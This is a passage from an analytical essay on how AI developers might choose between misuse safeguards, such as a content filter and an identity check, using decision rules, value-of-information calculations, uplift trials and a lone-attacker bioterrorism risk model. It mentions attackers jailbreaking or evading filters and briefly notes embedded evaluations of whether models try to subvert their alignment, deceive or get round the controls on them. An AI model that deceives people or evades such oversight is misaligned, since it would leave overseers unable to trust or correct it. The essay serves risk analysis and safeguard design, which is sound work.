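A developer with two admissible safeguards and money for one needs another rule to choose between them. The most cautious is *maximin*, which means choosing the option with the best worst result. In the worked example, that is the identity check, which nets $9M at worst, compared with $0.4M for the filter. A developer who uses the range of probabilities can instead compare each safeguard's lowest expected value. The identity check is still better, at $9M compared with $5.4M for the filter.

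Troffaes describes this second version as the best reply to an opponent who chooses the probabilities to hurt the decision-maker. This description suits safeguards better than it suits the weather, because safeguards do have opponents. Skilled attackers may seek out a developer whose filter they know how to beat, which would raise q for that developer. But attackers are trying to succeed, not to minimise the developer's net benefit, so the worst case may still be too pessimistic.

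Critics of maximin object that it ignores everything except each option's worst result. If the filter netted $1B instead of $17.2M at a skilled share of 0.2, maximin would still favour the identity check because its worst result is better. Using a range of probabilities reduces this problem, since even a 30% chance of gaining $1B would put the filter far ahead. But the problem returns as the range widens towards 0% to 100%, so the developers who know least would have to be the most cautious.

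Under *minimax regret*, the developer chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. The filter's largest regret is $8.6M, when q is 0.9, and the identity check's is $8.2M, when q is 0.2. The developer therefore chooses the identity check again, by a small margin. If the lower scenario put q at 0.18 instead of 0.2, the identity check's largest regret would rise to about $8.7M and the developer would choose the filter.

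Adding an option that nobody would choose can also reverse the result. Suppose the developer considers a waiting period for new accounts, which costs $10M. It stops 90% of the harm from novices but none of the harm from skilled attackers, who can buy old accounts.

| | Net benefit if q is 0.2 | Net benefit if q is 0.9 | Largest regret without the waiting period | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
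| Filter | $17.2M | $0.4M | $8.6M | $8.6M |
| Identity check | $9M | $9M | $8.2M | $9.8M |
| Waiting period | $18.8M | −$6.4M | – | $15.4M |

The waiting period has by far the largest maximum regret, so the developer rejects it. But it does best if q is 0.2, so including it in the comparison raises the identity check's regret in that case from $8.2M to $9.8M. The filter now has the smallest maximum regret, although nobody has learned anything new about the filter or the identity check. This is the older kind of rank reversal again, and a supplier could use it to help a product by getting an uncompetitive option added to the list.

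This reversal does not occur if regret is calculated from expected values as the probability that q is 0.9 varies from 0.3 to 0.7. The waiting period has the highest expected net benefit only if that probability is below about 0.19, so regret within this range is never measured against it. Adding an option that is best somewhere in the range could still cause a reversal.

The choice of range also affects the ranking. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the filter trails by up to $3.6M in expected net benefit and the identity check by up to $3.2M, so the identity check wins on regret. If the range were 0.2 to 0.6, the largest shortfalls would be $1.9M for the filter and $4.8M for the identity check, so the filter would win on regret, though the identity check would still win on the worst case. If the range were 0.3 to 0.45, the filter would lead throughout, so the ranking would be clear.

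A developer with no evidence for a probability of 0.5 has little more evidence for setting the limits of a range at 0.3 and 0.7. Supporters can reply that a wide range at least reflects how little the developer knows, but the wider the range, the fewer options the developer can discard. Bradley defends imprecise probabilities in a thesis that considers how to apply them to climate decisions, but reaches largely negative conclusions and finds that choices under such severe uncertainty are bound to be difficult.

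When there are two options and two scenarios, the option with the smaller maximum regret is always the one with the higher expected value if the scenarios are equally likely. A developer who chose by regret to avoid naming a probability would therefore have acted as if each scenario had a 50% probability.

### The two-bet argument

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people never assign a range of probabilities to a claim. Elga imagines offering someone two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. The person cares only about money, knows that both bets are coming and will not change their mind about the weather in between.

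Someone with a single probability of rain will always take at least one bet, because A is favourable below 60% and B is favourable above 40%. If the person's probability instead ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet is favourable in only part of the range, so the rules of Levi and Walley allow the person to refuse A and then B. Elga finds it absurd to refuse both bets when taking both guarantees $5, and concludes that no acceptable rule connects ranges of probability to rational choice.

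A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose its safety committee considers two measures. The first gains $15M if q is 0.2 and loses $10M if q is 0.9, and the second does the reverse. If the probability that q is 0.9 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, each measure's expected result is between a loss of $2.5M and a gain of $7.5M. A committee that considers the measures at separate meetings may reject both, and must do so if it judges each by its worst case, although adopting both would gain $5M for certain.

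Elga reports that Levi knew of such cases and accepted them because he saw no duty to use the same probability in two different decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply to Elga that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. One way is to compare whole plans. At every probability, refusing both bets is worse than accepting both, so all three rules for shortening the list would discard the plan of refusing both. The difficulty is sticking to the chosen plan, because someone who has already refused Bet A faces Bet B on its own, and the rules again allow them to refuse it. This is less of a problem for a company than for Elga's gambler, since a company can approve both measures in one budget.

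The sequence problem may be worse for the worst-case rule than for E-admissibility. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, notes that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued for E-admissibility over the worst-case rule when decisions come in sequence.

Elga also considers stricter rules, such as treating a range of probabilities as its midpoint. Someone whose probability of rain runs from 10% to 80% would then bet as if it were 45%, and would take both bets. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to justify an exact probability, it is hard to see how it could justify exact betting odds. Elga later published a correction, crediting Moss with an example of someone who follows the midpoint rule but whose bets fit no single probability. Elga's objection also applies to a developer who chooses between two safeguards by their largest expected shortfall,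 because that method always gives the same answer as the midpoint.

Elga's conclusion applies only to perfectly rational people. He allows that some of these rules might still guide less than ideal people in acting on vague beliefs, and every developer is less than ideal. But the committee loses $5M whether or not its members are ideal reasoners. Developers who use ranges can guard against such losses by reviewing their safeguards together, which they have good reason to do anyway.

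### Searching for the conditions of failure

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision-making* for deep uncertainty. Analysts have used it to plan water supplies and to compare ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. An analyst runs a simulation many times with different combinations of inputs, without first deciding how likely each combination is. The analyst then sets a standard, such as a regret of no more than $5M, marks the runs in which each option fails to meet it, and uses a statistical search to look for a simple description of those runs. The developer learns the conditions under which each option fails, and usually gets trade-offs instead of a strict ranking.

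The worked example can be solved without a simulation. Suppose q can take any value from 0 to 1 and a unit is worth between $0.3M and $1M. The identity check fails the $5M standard whenever q is below 1/3, whatever a unit is worth. The filter fails when q is above 0.75 at $0.4M per unit, or above 0.5 at $1M. For a developer who values a unit at $0.4M, either safeguard meets the standard if q is between 1/3 and 0.75, so the developer can ask whether q might lie outside that range instead of estimating it exactly. Security experts may find that easier to judge than the probability of one particular value.

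The analyst still decides which inputs to vary, how far to vary them and how much regret to tolerate. With a limit of $3M instead of $5M, both safeguards would pass only if q were between about 0.42 and 0.67. A critic can also object that people still need probabilities to decide whether a failure is likely enough to worry about. Lempert's approach at least postpones that judgement until people know which failures matter, and it can include runs from rival models of how misuse leads to harm.

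Knowing where each option fails can also help a developer design a better one. Suppose the developer can afford both safeguards, for $25M, and that within each group of attackers, getting past one makes it no easier to get past the other. Together they would stop 92% of the harm from novices and 68% of the harm from skilled attackers. At $1M per unit, the pair would net $62.2M if q is 0.2 and $45.4M if q is 0.9. It would beat either safeguard alone in both cases, so the developer could choose it without resolving the disagreement about q. At $0.4M per unit, the pair would net only $9.9M if q is 0.2 and $3.2M if q is 0.9, so having the option to buy both would not settle the choice.

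Lempert and colleagues often favour plans that change as events unfold. The developer could install the filter now and switch to the identity check if skilled attackers turn out to cause most of the harm. That plan depends on finding out who the attackers are before they succeed.

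## Paying for evidence before paying for protection

A developer that plans to switch safeguards once it knows who its attackers are needs a way to find out, but it will rarely buy one if it ranks options by cost per unit of risk removed. Suppose the developer in the worked example could start a logging programme, in which analysts study records of suspicious use and ban some of the attackers they find. The programme costs $3M a year, and the bans remove 5 units of risk. (These figures are illustrative too.) That is $0.6M per unit, much more than the identity check's $0.25M. If a unit is worth $0.4M, the programme removes $2M of risk for $3M, so on its own it loses $1M.

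The developer may still do best to buy the logs first. At that value per unit, the filter nets $17.2M if the skilled share, q, is 0.2 and $0.4M if it is 0.9, while the identity check nets $9M either way. If the two values of q are equally likely, the filter nets $8.8M on average, so a developer who has to choose now takes the identity check and expects $9M. A developer who learns q first will install the filter if q is 0.2 and the identity check if q is 0.9, for an expected $13.1M. Knowing q is therefore worth $4.1M, about four times the logging programme's net loss.

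People who favour this approach fund the measure they expect to most improve later decisions, and they fund it early. They accept expected value, but ranking safeguards by how much risk they remove leaves out the decision whether to gather more evidence, which Claxton treated separately. The case for gathering evidence is strongest when two safeguards rank closely, when there is great uncertainty about which is better, and when the developer will keep the chosen one for years. All three conditions may well hold for safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

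### Perfect, partial and sample information

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) defines three quantities. In the formulas below, NB(a, θ) is the net benefit of option a when the uncertain inputs have the values θ. E means the average over the decision-maker's probabilities, max means taking the best option, and the vertical bar means "given".

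perfect information: EVPI = E[max NB(a, θ)] − max E[NB(a, θ)]

partial information about one input φ: EVPPI = E[max E(NB(a, θ) | φ)] − max E[NB(a, θ)]

sample information from a study with results Z: EVSI = E[max E(NB(a, θ) | Z)] − max E[NB(a, θ)]

The last term, which is the same in all three, is what the decision-maker expects from choosing now ($9M in the example). The first term is what they expect from choosing after learning everything, one input, or the results of one imperfect study. The *expected net benefit of sampling* is the EVSI minus the cost of the study.

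When several inputs are uncertain, the one that changes the results most may not be the one most worth learning. Suppose the pathway's total harm is equally likely to be 50 or 150 units, whatever q is. The identity check's net benefit then goes from a loss of $3M at 50 units to a gain of $21M at 150, and the total also changes the filter's average result more than q does. Yet learning the total is worth only $1.5M, because it helps only if the total is 50, when the developer would do best to buy nothing. Learning q is still worth $4.1M. An analyst who varied one input at a time would probably recommend studying the total instead. Learning both is worth $4.85M, less than the sum of the two values, because they partly correct the same mistake.

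Real evidence is imperfect, so suppose the logs indicate the correct value of q 75% of the time, whether that value is 0.2 or 0.9. If they indicate 0.2, the filter's expected net benefit rises to $13.0M and the developer installs it. If they indicate 0.9, the filter's expected net benefit falls to $4.6M and the developer stays with the identity check, which has a net benefit of $9M. The two results are equally likely, so the expected net benefit with the logs is $11.0M, which makes them worth $2.0M as evidence.

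| Reliability of the logs | Value of the information | Value of the 5 units removed | Programme's result after its $3M cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | $0 | $2M | −$1.0M |
| 60% | $0.74M | $2M | −$0.26M |
| 75% | $2.0M | $2M | $1.0M |
| 100% | $4.1M | $2M | $3.1M |

The programme breaks even at a reliability of about 63%. Below about 51%, the information is worth nothing, because the identity check would still rank slightly ahead even if the result favoured the filter.

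The calculation is harder in a model with dozens of inputs, but the analyst can use the same draws that produced the acceptability curve. For each option, Jackson and colleagues use the draws to fit a curve that predicts net benefit from the input in question. The curve estimates the net benefit the developer would expect from that option after learning the input, so the analyst can take the higher prediction in each draw and average the results.

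### When an answer is worth having

Information has value only if it might change the decision. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a policy is worth adopting if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. Using a model, they estimate that halving air pollution from transport would prevent about 375, with a plausible range of 120 to 800. On current evidence, the decision-maker would reject the policy, so a study could be useful only by showing that the true figure is above 500. If the whole range were below 500, the study could not change the decision, however wide the range.

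The same goes for the skilled share, q. If q could only be 0.2 or 0.4, the filter would net $17.2M or $12.4M and beat the identity check either way. So learning q would be worth nothing, even though the developer would be unsure of both q and how much harm the filter prevents.

The value of information depends on a probability, like everything else in an expected-value ranking, so critics can still object to the even odds. But the developer doesn't need an exact probability here. If the probability that q is 0.9 lies anywhere in the earlier range of 0.3 to 0.7, perfect information about q is worth at least $2.5M. The logs lose only $1M as protection, so learning first beats choosing now. The developer can therefore rank "find out, then choose" above either safeguard, even with no grounds for ranking the safeguards themselves. The result is weaker for imperfect evidence. Logs that are 75%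 reliable pay for themselves only if the probability is between about 0.36 and 0.62, because someone who leans further towards one answer needs better evidence to change course.

Unlike protection, information can also be used by others. If ten developers face the same choice and q is the same for all of them, an answer is worth $41M to the group. But no developer would pay more than $4.1M for it alone, and each would rather another paid. This is a reason for governments or industry bodies to fund evidence that no single developer would buy.

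### What real measures reveal

Logs and monitoring bear most directly on who the attackers are. Analysts can see how often someone tries, how they change their requests after a refusal, and whether they seem to know the subject. Estimating q requires more than attackers' behaviour on one service, but few other sources record what attackers do.

By paying outsiders to find jailbreaks, the developer can learn how hard the filter is to bypass. If dozens of experienced people fail for weeks, the filter probably stops more than 20% of the harm from skilled attackers. A bounty provides almost no evidence about how many such attackers exist, so it would make the estimate of the filter's effect more precise but leave q as uncertain as before.

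Repeated testing can show whether last month's estimate still holds. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of deployed models with 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' scores barely moved, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A developer or regulator who estimated the burden on honest users in October would have had the wrong figure by November. Such tests are cheap, and they inform both the cost and the effect estimates used to rank safeguards.

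In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group of vetted users and then widens access. The developer soon learns how often its filter obstructs real research, but learns much less about attackers, most of whom are not in the vetted group. A staged release is attractive mainly because the developer can still change the safeguards, or stop, before most people have access.

Outside assessors can make evidence more believable. Regulators may discount a developer's account of its own logs. In the worked example, raising the logs' reliability from 60% to 75% adds about $1.3M to their value and turns the programme from a loss into a gain. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because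 some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Assessors can examine this material and publish reasoned conclusions instead.

Six METR staff work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to redact some sensitive findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, freely gives METR's main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Regulators can act on the conclusions if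 they trust METR, but they cannot check them against the redacted evidence, and other developers cannot use that evidence in their own estimates.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and may publicly explain the limits they worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief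 executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but welcomed the choice of assessors.

The work at Apollo Research and Transluce is mainly about models that act against their developers' wishes, so it will provide little evidence about q. But the same kind of access could answer questions about misuse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model as much as on the model itself, for instance on whether a company's monitors cover every deployment. An outsider who tests only the finished model cannot find that out.

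### How safeguards distort the evidence about themselves

Once a safeguard is running, the attackers the developer can observe are no longer a fair sample. If q is 0.2, the filter leaves 16 of the novices' 80 units of harm and 16 of the skilled attackers' 20. Because the filter blocks most of the novices' harm, an analyst who studied only the harmful use that got past it would conclude that q is 0.5 and underrate the filter. At $1M per unit, the developer would then replace the filter with the identity check and lose $13M a year.

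The identity check stops 60% of the harm from both groups, so it leaves the mix unchanged. At $0.4M per unit, it is also very slightly more cost-effective on current evidence. These two facts make it the better safeguard to have in place while the developer studies its attackers. A real identity check would not affect both groups equally, since skilled attackers are presumably better at borrowing accounts.

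Analysts can correct part of the distortion by counting the requests the filter blocked, but they cannot count people who heard about the filter and never tried, or went straight to another model. Skilled attackers who pass their requests off as ordinary research cause the opposite error, because analysts count them as honest users. If flagged requests fall by half after a filter goes live, attackers may have given up, which removes the risk, gone elsewhere, which moves it, or learned to avoid the flags, which hides it. The logs could look much the same in all three cases.

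As a partial remedy, testers can send disguised dangerous requests through ordinary accounts. The analysts don't know which requests are tests, so the share of tests they catch gives a rough estimate of the share of real attacks they catch. The estimate will be too high if real attackers are cleverer than the testers. Another partial remedy is to log requests for a few weeks before announcing the filter and switching it on, which gives a cleaner baseline but leaves attacks unfiltered during those weeks.

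Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a nearly useless way to test the identity check. If the pathway again carries a 1% yearly chance of a single catastrophe, and the check either cuts that to 0.4% or does nothing, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 96% with a working check and 90% with a worthless one. Someone who began with even odds that the check works would, after ten such years, put the probability at about 51.5%.

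### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift trials avoid the distortion by recruiting ordinary people and randomly assigning them to work with or without an AI model. An early wet-lab pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), did this on a small scale. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest such trial so far with the nonprofit Active Site in the summer of 2025, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of the time with their safety classifiers switched off.

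Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it, a difference too small to mean anything by itself. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so the null result is compatible with a good deal of uplift.

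Other results do suggest some uplift. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is probably the most useful number in the paper, because it means those models are unlikely to give people like these participants a very large uplift.

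A finding like this can change a ranking of safeguards. Suppose the developer had estimated that novices and skilled attackers each did 50 units of harm. Valuing each unit at $0.4M, it had calculated a net benefit of $10M for the filter and $9M for the identity check. If the trial convinced the developer that novices do only half that much harm, its estimate for the whole pathway would fall to 75 units, two-thirds of them from skilled attackers. The filter would then net $2M and the identity check $3M.

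But the evidence aged quickly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. On the DNA assembly task, only 29 people in the AI group had both the right pieces of DNA and the right method, and 12 succeeded, so as many as 41% of those who could have succeeded did. Originally, 56 people had been coded as asking for the right materials, which made hands-on skill look like the main barrier. Many of them had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

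Computer-only studies already point that way. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to models improved substantially and beat experts on several sets of questions, though the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A developer who treated the laboratory trial as a current estimate of uplift would probably underestimate the risk, but the computer tasks alone leave out laboratory work.

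### How the trial moved forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute set out to learn whether a result changes anyone's mind. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

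The forecasters also estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak, such as an attack or a laboratory accident, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

In the worked example, a fall of one-third in the pathway's harm, with q still at even odds, is enough to reverse the choice. The identity check was ahead by $0.2M before the fall, but afterwards the filter would net an expected $2.5M and the identity check $1M. For the 30 forecasters who did not change their forecasts, the trial would have been worth nothing in any decision that depended on outbreak risk.

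Whoever pays for a study has to weigh every result it might have, so the trial should not be valued only by the result it produced. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about some other possible results. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. If half the AI group succeeded, the figure would be 1.3%. So a trial of this kind can, at least in principle, change informed estimates of the risk several-fold.

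The forecasts also drew closer together. In the first survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and in the second the range was notably narrower. Agreement would help a regulator who has to defend one figure to many people. But the forecasters had seen each other's estimates as well as the trial results. People tend to move towards a group whether or not it is right, so Parry and colleagues cannot tell how much of the narrowing came from the evidence.

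### Late evidence, idle evidence and evidence bought with harm

Delay is the most practical objection to paying for evidence first. METR (2026), in lessons from running the trial, reports that it cost $1.9M and took a team of four more than a year, during which four new leading models came out. A developer may be selling its next model by the time it learns how much the current one helps novices. Toxicologists have the same problem with slow animal tests, and *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* deals with it by counting the delay to the decision as part of a test's cost.

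How much delay matters depends on what protects the model in the meantime. A developer who installed nothing for a year while it studied its logs would give up $9M and need more than two years of better choices to earn it back. If it installs the identity check first and switches if the logs show that the filter is better, it loses only the cost of switching, compared with choosing now. It would then need to use a perfect answer for only about three months to cover the logging programme's $1M loss, or a 75%-reliable one for about six months. Logs also have the advantage of tracking changes in attackers' behaviour, whereas a trial covers only one point in time. METR proposes running trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each new model in between, and points out that adding another model to a trial is cheap once the participants are there.

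Evidence can also arrive on time and not affect the decision. A developer who has spent two years building a filter may find reasons to keep it whatever is in the logs, and one whose regulator requires identity checks has to use them regardless. In either case the information has no value, and the logging programme should be judged only on its 5 units. To avoid waste, the developer can write down beforehand which results would lead it to which choice. If it cannot name a result that would change its plans, it should spend the money on protection. Such a list would also expose anyone who calls for more research only to delay acting.

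The most serious objection is that gathering some evidence leads to deaths. Suppose the developer could learn q for certain by leaving the model unprotected for three months and watching who misused it. It would give up a quarter of the identity check's $9M, about $2.3M, to gain $4.1M a year, so a simple expected-value calculation favors doing so. If the pathway is a yearly 1% chance of a $4B catastrophe, the same decision raises the chance of catastrophe over those months from 0.1% to 0.25%. The people who would suffer it have not agreed to the experiment and do not gain the information. A supporter of expected value can correctly reply that any release of the model exposes people to some risk without their agreement, but this does not justify adding to the risk when logs behind an identity check could give much the same answer. Only a developer with no safer way of learning q would have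 to choose between the information and the added risk.

METR similarly thinks that it may be tolerable to release a model and tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds more danger, as long as misuse is unlikely and the developer still controls the model. It does not extend this to releases that nobody can undo or to cases where the stakes between trials are too high. METR also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Evidence that a different safeguard would be better is of little use to a developer that has only one ready to install.

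## How many attackers there are, and how skilled

Developers could skip much of the argument about how to rank safeguards if they knew how many people would misuse their models and how skilled those people were, but nobody has good figures for either. A very poor estimate of the number of attackers is often good enough for ranking safeguards, because the number tends to affect competing safeguards in the same way, while the mix of skills affects them differently.

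### When the number matters

In the worked example, the filter and the identity check cost the same however many attackers there are, and each stops a fixed percentage of the harm. Doubling the number of attackers therefore doubles the risk each safeguard removes and halves its cost per unit of risk removed. An analyst could be wrong about the number by a factor of a hundred without changing the ranking. The number matters more to a developer who ranks by net benefit, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling the value of each unit of risk removed, which can change the best choice.

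The ranking by cost per unit can reverse if one safeguard has a fixed cost and the other's cost grows with the number of attackers. Suppose a service has 100 million users. Its software could flag 0.1% of them each year for staff to review at $100 each, which would cost $10M and catch 90% of attackers. Alternatively, investigators could follow up leads, such as tips from other companies, at $20,000 per attacker caught.

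| Attackers | Caught by review | Review: cost per attacker caught | Investigation: cost per attacker caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | $111,000 | $20,000 |
| 556 | 500 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | $1,100 | $20,000 |

The two options tie at about 556 attackers, because $10M divided by 90% of 556 is about $20,000. Review may also work less well when attackers are rare. With 10,000 attackers, about one flagged account in 11 belongs to an attacker. With 100 attackers, one in 1,111 does, and staff who almost never see a real case will probably miss some. To choose between the two options, a developer only needs enough evidence to tell whether there are more or fewer than about 556 attackers.

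### A model of lone attackers

The number is probably far below 556 for at least one pathway. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that a "lone wolf" engineers a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Lone wolves here include groups of up to five, as long as no state or terrorist organisation directs them. The model multiplies six factors:

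expected yearly deaths = number of people with the means × chance of making the virus in a laboratory × chance of overcoming practical obstacles × share who try in a given year × chance that the attack becomes an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Righetti estimates these factors for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in STEM fields, and everyone else who could afford the equipment. The first factor has the best evidence because the United States publishes figures on degrees and wealth that an analyst can scale up to the world.

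The chance of success in the laboratory is much less certain. For STEM graduates, an earlier panel of 12 experts put it between 0% and 5%. Other estimates were about 1%, based on a forecasting survey, and about 0.02%, based on error rates in other technical work such as surgery. Righetti settled on 1%. Comparisons for practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police, include plots to kill American presidents, about 6% of which injured or killed the target, and sophisticated heists, 78% of which succeeded.

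The share of people who try is even harder to estimate, because almost nobody has tried. Righetti counted roughly two STEM graduates in 30 years who might have pursued an epidemic virus if they could, or about 0.01 per million graduates a year. Plots against presidents are about ten times as common, at roughly 0.1 per million Americans a year. The chosen figure for STEM graduates, 0.03 per million a year, lies between the two.

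In the main AI scenario, a randomised trial shows that a model enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months, and expert judges rate the attack plans it helps people write as satisfactory. If the developer adds no safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000.

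Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The experts expected the number of capable people to reach only about 350,000. Their estimates support Righetti's figures less than they seem to, because the reviewers had read a draft that contained those figures. Even so, some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same factor did not overlap.

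Estimates of the number of capable people have also changed quickly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cited a figure of 30,000 worldwide, based partly on earlier work by Righetti. It used this figure to argue that better access to information need not make attacks much more likely, since so few people had the skills and materials. Righetti's newer baseline, which excludes any further help from AI, is three times as high.

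The number of people able to attack is very different from the number who try. If people who would fail are as likely to try as those who would succeed, Righetti's central figures imply that about 2.6 people a year worldwide would spend at least a month on such an attack, or 5.2 with AI help. Even if all 5.2 used one service, reviewing flagged accounts would cost about $2.1M for each attacker caught. Investigation would rank first by a wide margin if investigators had leads. But a developer with few leads would still have good reason to pay $2.1M for review to stop one attempt, because each attempt in the AI scenario has an expected toll of about 2,700 deaths.

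### How the harm divides between groups

Righetti's model can also be used to roughly estimate the skilled share, q, by treating the biology PhDs as the skilled attackers. It assumes that an attack does the same expected harm whoever carries it out, so each group's share of successful attacks is also its share of the harm. Multiplying the central estimates gives the last three rows of the table, which may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

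| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success: baseline / with AI help | 20% / 40% | 1% / 11% | 0.1% / 1% |
| Overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Try each year, per million: baseline / with AI help | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Share of harm, baseline | 74% | 19% | 6% |
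| Share of harm, with AI help | 21% | 60% | 18% |
| Share of the harm that AI adds | 12% | 67% | 20% |

Righetti's executive summary gives 33% instead of 26% for practical success in the two larger groups, which would lower the PhDs' share to 70% in the baseline and 18% with AI help. The summary tables also label that row as the share who would be caught or stopped, although the text and the totals treat it as the share who succeed. An analyst who took the label literally would put the PhDs' baseline share at about a third, moving it from above to below the 2/3 at which the filter and the identity check tie.

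The identity check removes risk more cheaply than the filter when q is 0.74, but less cheaply when q is 0.21. AI help reverses this ranking because it makes laboratory success 11 times as likely for STEM graduates but only twice as likely for PhDs.

However, a safeguard on a model can remove only the harm that the model adds, so the bottom row is the best guide to q. It puts q at 0.12, where the filter ranks first by a wide margin. This ranking depends on how well the model teaches beginners. Suppose a weaker model also doubled the PhDs' success rate but raised that of STEM graduates only from 1% to 2%, without helping anyone else or leading more people to try. PhDs would then account for 79% of the added harm, and the identity check would rank first. A developer might therefore need to change safeguards between models even if the potential attackers stayed the same.

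The ranking also depends on who is willing to try. Righetti's 90% range for the rate at which PhDs try is 0.03 to 3 per million a year. That uncertainty alone puts their share of the harm between 23% and 97% in the baseline, and between 3% and 73% with AI help. Their share of the added harm is between 1% and 59%, which favours the filter across the whole range. That share would reach two-thirds only if a PhD were about 70 times as likely to try as a STEM graduate. Righetti assumes five times in the AI scenario, but most respondents to the forecasting survey thought PhDs were orders of magnitude more likely to try. Righetti gave the survey less weight because some of its answers seemed unreasonably high.

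Several reviewers also doubted that attacks by PhDs and novices are equally likely to become epidemics. If PhDs' attacks did more harm on average, q would be higher, but they would have to do about 14 times as much harm as other people's attacks to raise q to two-thirds.

A degree in biology is also a poor measure of skill at getting round the filter. A computer scientist counts as a STEM graduate in Righetti's model and may be much better at finding jailbreaks than a virologist. Persistence probably matters too. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. According to the survey, about 85% of STEM graduates' overall chance of success comes from those who would keep going for six months or more. They would have plenty of time to look for jailbreaks, so the filter may stop much less than 80% of the harm from novices. If q is 0.12,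 the filter still has the lower cost per unit as long as it stops at least 43% of that harm.

### What developers have caught

Developers' records cover real attackers, but the published counts are hard to compare with Righetti's estimates or with each other. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If each account belonged to a different person and there were no other attackers, reviewing flagged accounts in the illustrative service would cost about $13,000 per attacker caught and would rank ahead of investigation. If the attackers held more than 1.5 accounts each on average, investigation would rank first. The true number of attackers could also be much higher, because Anthropic included only cases with enough detail to study and cannot count attackers it missed.

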